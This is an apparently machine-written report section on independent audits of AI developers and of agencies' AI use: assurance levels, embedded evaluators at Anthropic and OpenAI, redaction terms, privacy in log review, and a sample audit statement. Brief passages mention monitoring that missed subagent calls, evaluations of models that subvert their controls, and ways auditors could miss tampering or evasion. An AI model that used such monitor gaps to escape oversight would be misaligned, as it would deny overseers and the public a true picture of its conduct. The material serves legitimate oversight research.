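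An auditor has less reason to be lenient when the audited party can neither pay nor dismiss it. Central payment was part of the package that cut false passes by about 80% in Gujarat, but it does not determine who appoints the auditor. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment in 2026, although it received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Either company could therefore choose not to invite a critical reviewer back.

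A regulator could appoint auditors for fixed terms and pay them from a levy on the industry. But auditors with secure jobs may become careless or too friendly with the staff they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Rotating auditors also helps, though each new team has to learn the company's systems.

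### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine many of these features in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels apply to audits of a developer's safety and security, including its defences against misuse. Such audits cover much more than usage logs. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through its programming interface, and some internal information | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
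| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, and authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
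| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout, and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

AAL-2 auditors can catch sloppiness, but they assume that the company isn't deceiving them. Their clean result could be good evidence that employees weren't careless, but little evidence that a chief executive who controls the records was honest. Auditors start to address deliberate deception at AAL-3, which is also the first level that requires someone other than the company to pay them.

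In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Even AAL-4 might not settle Forethought's concern about heads of state, because it would probably need government involvement for enforcement and access to secret information, which is a problem if the suspect runs the government.

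A high assurance level also doesn't guarantee that the auditors looked for the misuse a reader cares about. One sample conclusion for AAL-2 is that the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. That conclusion could be true even if an employee misused the model every day.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to that of its own risk staff. They can test live systems, question employees and read internal documents, then check each source against the others. During its three-week pilot at Anthropic, METR found that the company's monitoring missed calls to subagents entirely. Evaluators who tested the model only through its public interface could not have seen this.

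Charnock et al. recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They compare this to nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Evaluators who are always present don't need to announce a visit, and they can check whether a repair still works months later. But they may lose some independence by working beside the same people for years, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues based elsewhere periodically review their findings.

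These assessments can be expensive. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis for six days of on-site work. Companies also worry that a court could force evaluators to hand over what they learn. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

An agreement could reassure companies by letting them withdraw before the evaluators publish, but this would make the published clean reports much less informative. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find serious problems in 20. If the companies block those 20 reports, the public sees only the 80 clean ones. In the version of this exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe, the evaluators would still disclose that each assessment took place, so readers could see that 20 reports were missing and become more suspicious of those companies.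 Charnock and colleagues prefer a guarantee that companies can't block publication at all.

They also want a set route for reporting serious findings, first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if the problem remains. In extreme cases, the evaluators could go to a government body. This order makes sense for a faulty monitor, but evaluators who suspected the chief executive would need to go straight to the board.

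Charnock and colleagues focus on risks from a developer's own AI agents rather than misuse by people. Where the same monitors and reviewers have to catch both, an assessment that tests the whole path from flag to human decision could help with either.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". By mid-October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work.

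Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from November 5, shows how much a company can redact. It estimates how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose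 whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and know that they can't check much of the best evidence for them.

These terms still allowed disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator's clean results are more believable if it has also published conclusions the company may not have welcomed.

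OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitors |
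| Transluce | How well internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. None of the four evaluators has announced a search for misuse by OpenAI's staff or customers.

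Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could be a serious obstacle if an employee reported that an executive had switched off a log and no other evidence survived. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

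The right to request delays also makes silence hard to interpret. If an evaluator has published nothing by spring, it may have found no problems, or it may be holding its report while OpenAI fixes one.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of credible evaluators and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer. Apollo has the right to explain those limits publicly, which should help readers distinguish an inconclusive investigation from a clean one.

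### What the law and the White House accord require

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. According to Charnock and colleagues, those rules require each developer to publish a framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. An auditor might need to examine usage logs if the developer promised in its framework to monitor them. But the provisions Charnock and colleagues quote don't require a search for misuse, and leave the developer to hire its own auditor.

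The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic describes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, does not mention usage logs. OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If he is right, a company can keep its promise without letting anyone search its logs for misuse by people. SB 315 covers large developers and the accord covers its signatories, so a government department that only uses AI does not have to audit its own staff under either.

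### Private and classified records

A more thorough audit usually means that more people read private conversations. Software can partly address this by scanning every session inside a secure system and releasing only those it flags. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for information too sensitive to share directly. If the software rarely raises false alarms, people read few innocent conversations.

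Auditors who see only the records that monitoring software flagged can't tell what it missed. They can test the software on made-up cases of misuse without exposing anyone's private information, but this only measures how well it detects the kinds of misuse they thought to include. To look for anything else, someone has to read unflagged sessions. To protect privacy, the reviewers could work in a clean room, an isolated environment from which they can't remove copies, and the auditors could strip out names. Without names, though, a reviewer might not realise that a manager was asking about one of their own employees.

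Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let auditors run tests without seeing the company's data and without showing the company the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with OpenMined, which makes privacy software, but only on small systems outside normal operation.

An organisation could also give the most sensitive access only to its internal auditors, who report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that in-house teams reduce the security risk but raise more doubts about independence. It also considers a mixed model, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. This may work well for misuse by junior staff, but if the suspect is the chief executive, the outside specialists should be able to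 choose what they see.

Classified systems are harder still to audit, because most auditors aren't allowed to read the records. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 may require auditors with security clearances. Without revealing any conversation, these auditors could publish how many sessions they read, how many planted cases the reviewers caught and whether redactions affected the conclusion. If the size of the log is secret, they could report the highest possible rate of misuse instead of a number of sessions. But a leader who can revoke clearances can in effect dismiss the auditors. Sending the full report to a legislative committee as well as the agency would give that leader less control over who learns of a finding.

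### A model audit statement

Suppose auditors examine an agency's AI use and find nothing. Their statement might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Item | What the auditors report |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | "We audited the agency's two AI assistants from January to June. We did not audit its classified network, AI features in other software or personal accounts." |
| Share of use logged | "The provider billed the agency for 10.2 million sessions. The log holds 10 million of these, or 98%. We do not know what the rest contained." |
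| Definition of a finding | "We counted any session that broke the AI policy in force on January 1, whatever the user's intent." |
| Records examined | "A monitor read all 10 million sessions, and our staff read the 5,000 it flagged. They also read 10,000 unflagged sessions that we drew at random." |
| Measured sensitivity | "We planted 60 violations in the log. The monitor and our staff together caught 54, or 90%. In a separate test on unflagged sessions, our staff recognised 48 of 60, or 80%." |
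| Result | "We found no violations. We asked about 85 sessions and confirmed every explanation from records that predate the audit." |
| Most misuse we could have missed in the log, at 95% confidence | "Two violations of the kinds we planted, or about 5,500 sessions containing misuse that the monitor cannot recognise." |
| Independence | "A central fund paid us. The agency could not choose or dismiss us, and it redacted nothing." |

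The two limits allow for chance in both the sensitivity tests and the search. The auditors split the 5% risk of error equally between them, so each gets 2.5%. The first test then supports a sensitivity of at least 79%. If there were two violations, an audit with 79% sensitivity would miss both about 4% of the time, which is more than the 2.5% allowed for the search. If there were three, it would miss all three less than 1% of the time. The audit can therefore rule out three or more violations, but not two. For misuse that the monitor can't recognise, the staff's true sensitivity could be as low as 68%, which raises the limit from 3,750 sessions to about 5,500.

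The limit of two holds only if misses are independent. If the six planted cases that went undetected all relied on the same trick, a person who used it every day might never be caught. The auditors should tell the agency's monitoring team what those cases had in common, but publishing the details would help people avoid detection.

An agency may dislike this statement because 5,500 possible violations would make an alarming headline, even though the figure measures the limits of the audit and isn't evidence that anyone broke a rule. "No evidence of misuse was found" sounds better and is also true, but it is less informative because it could equally describe an audit of ten sessions picked by the agency head.

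The full statement lets readers work out how far to change their minds. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that there was exactly one violation, and assumes that a violation is as likely to be logged as any other session. A clean result should lower that probability to about 1.3% if the violation would be of a kind the auditors planted, but leave it at almost exactly 10% if the monitor couldn't recognise it.
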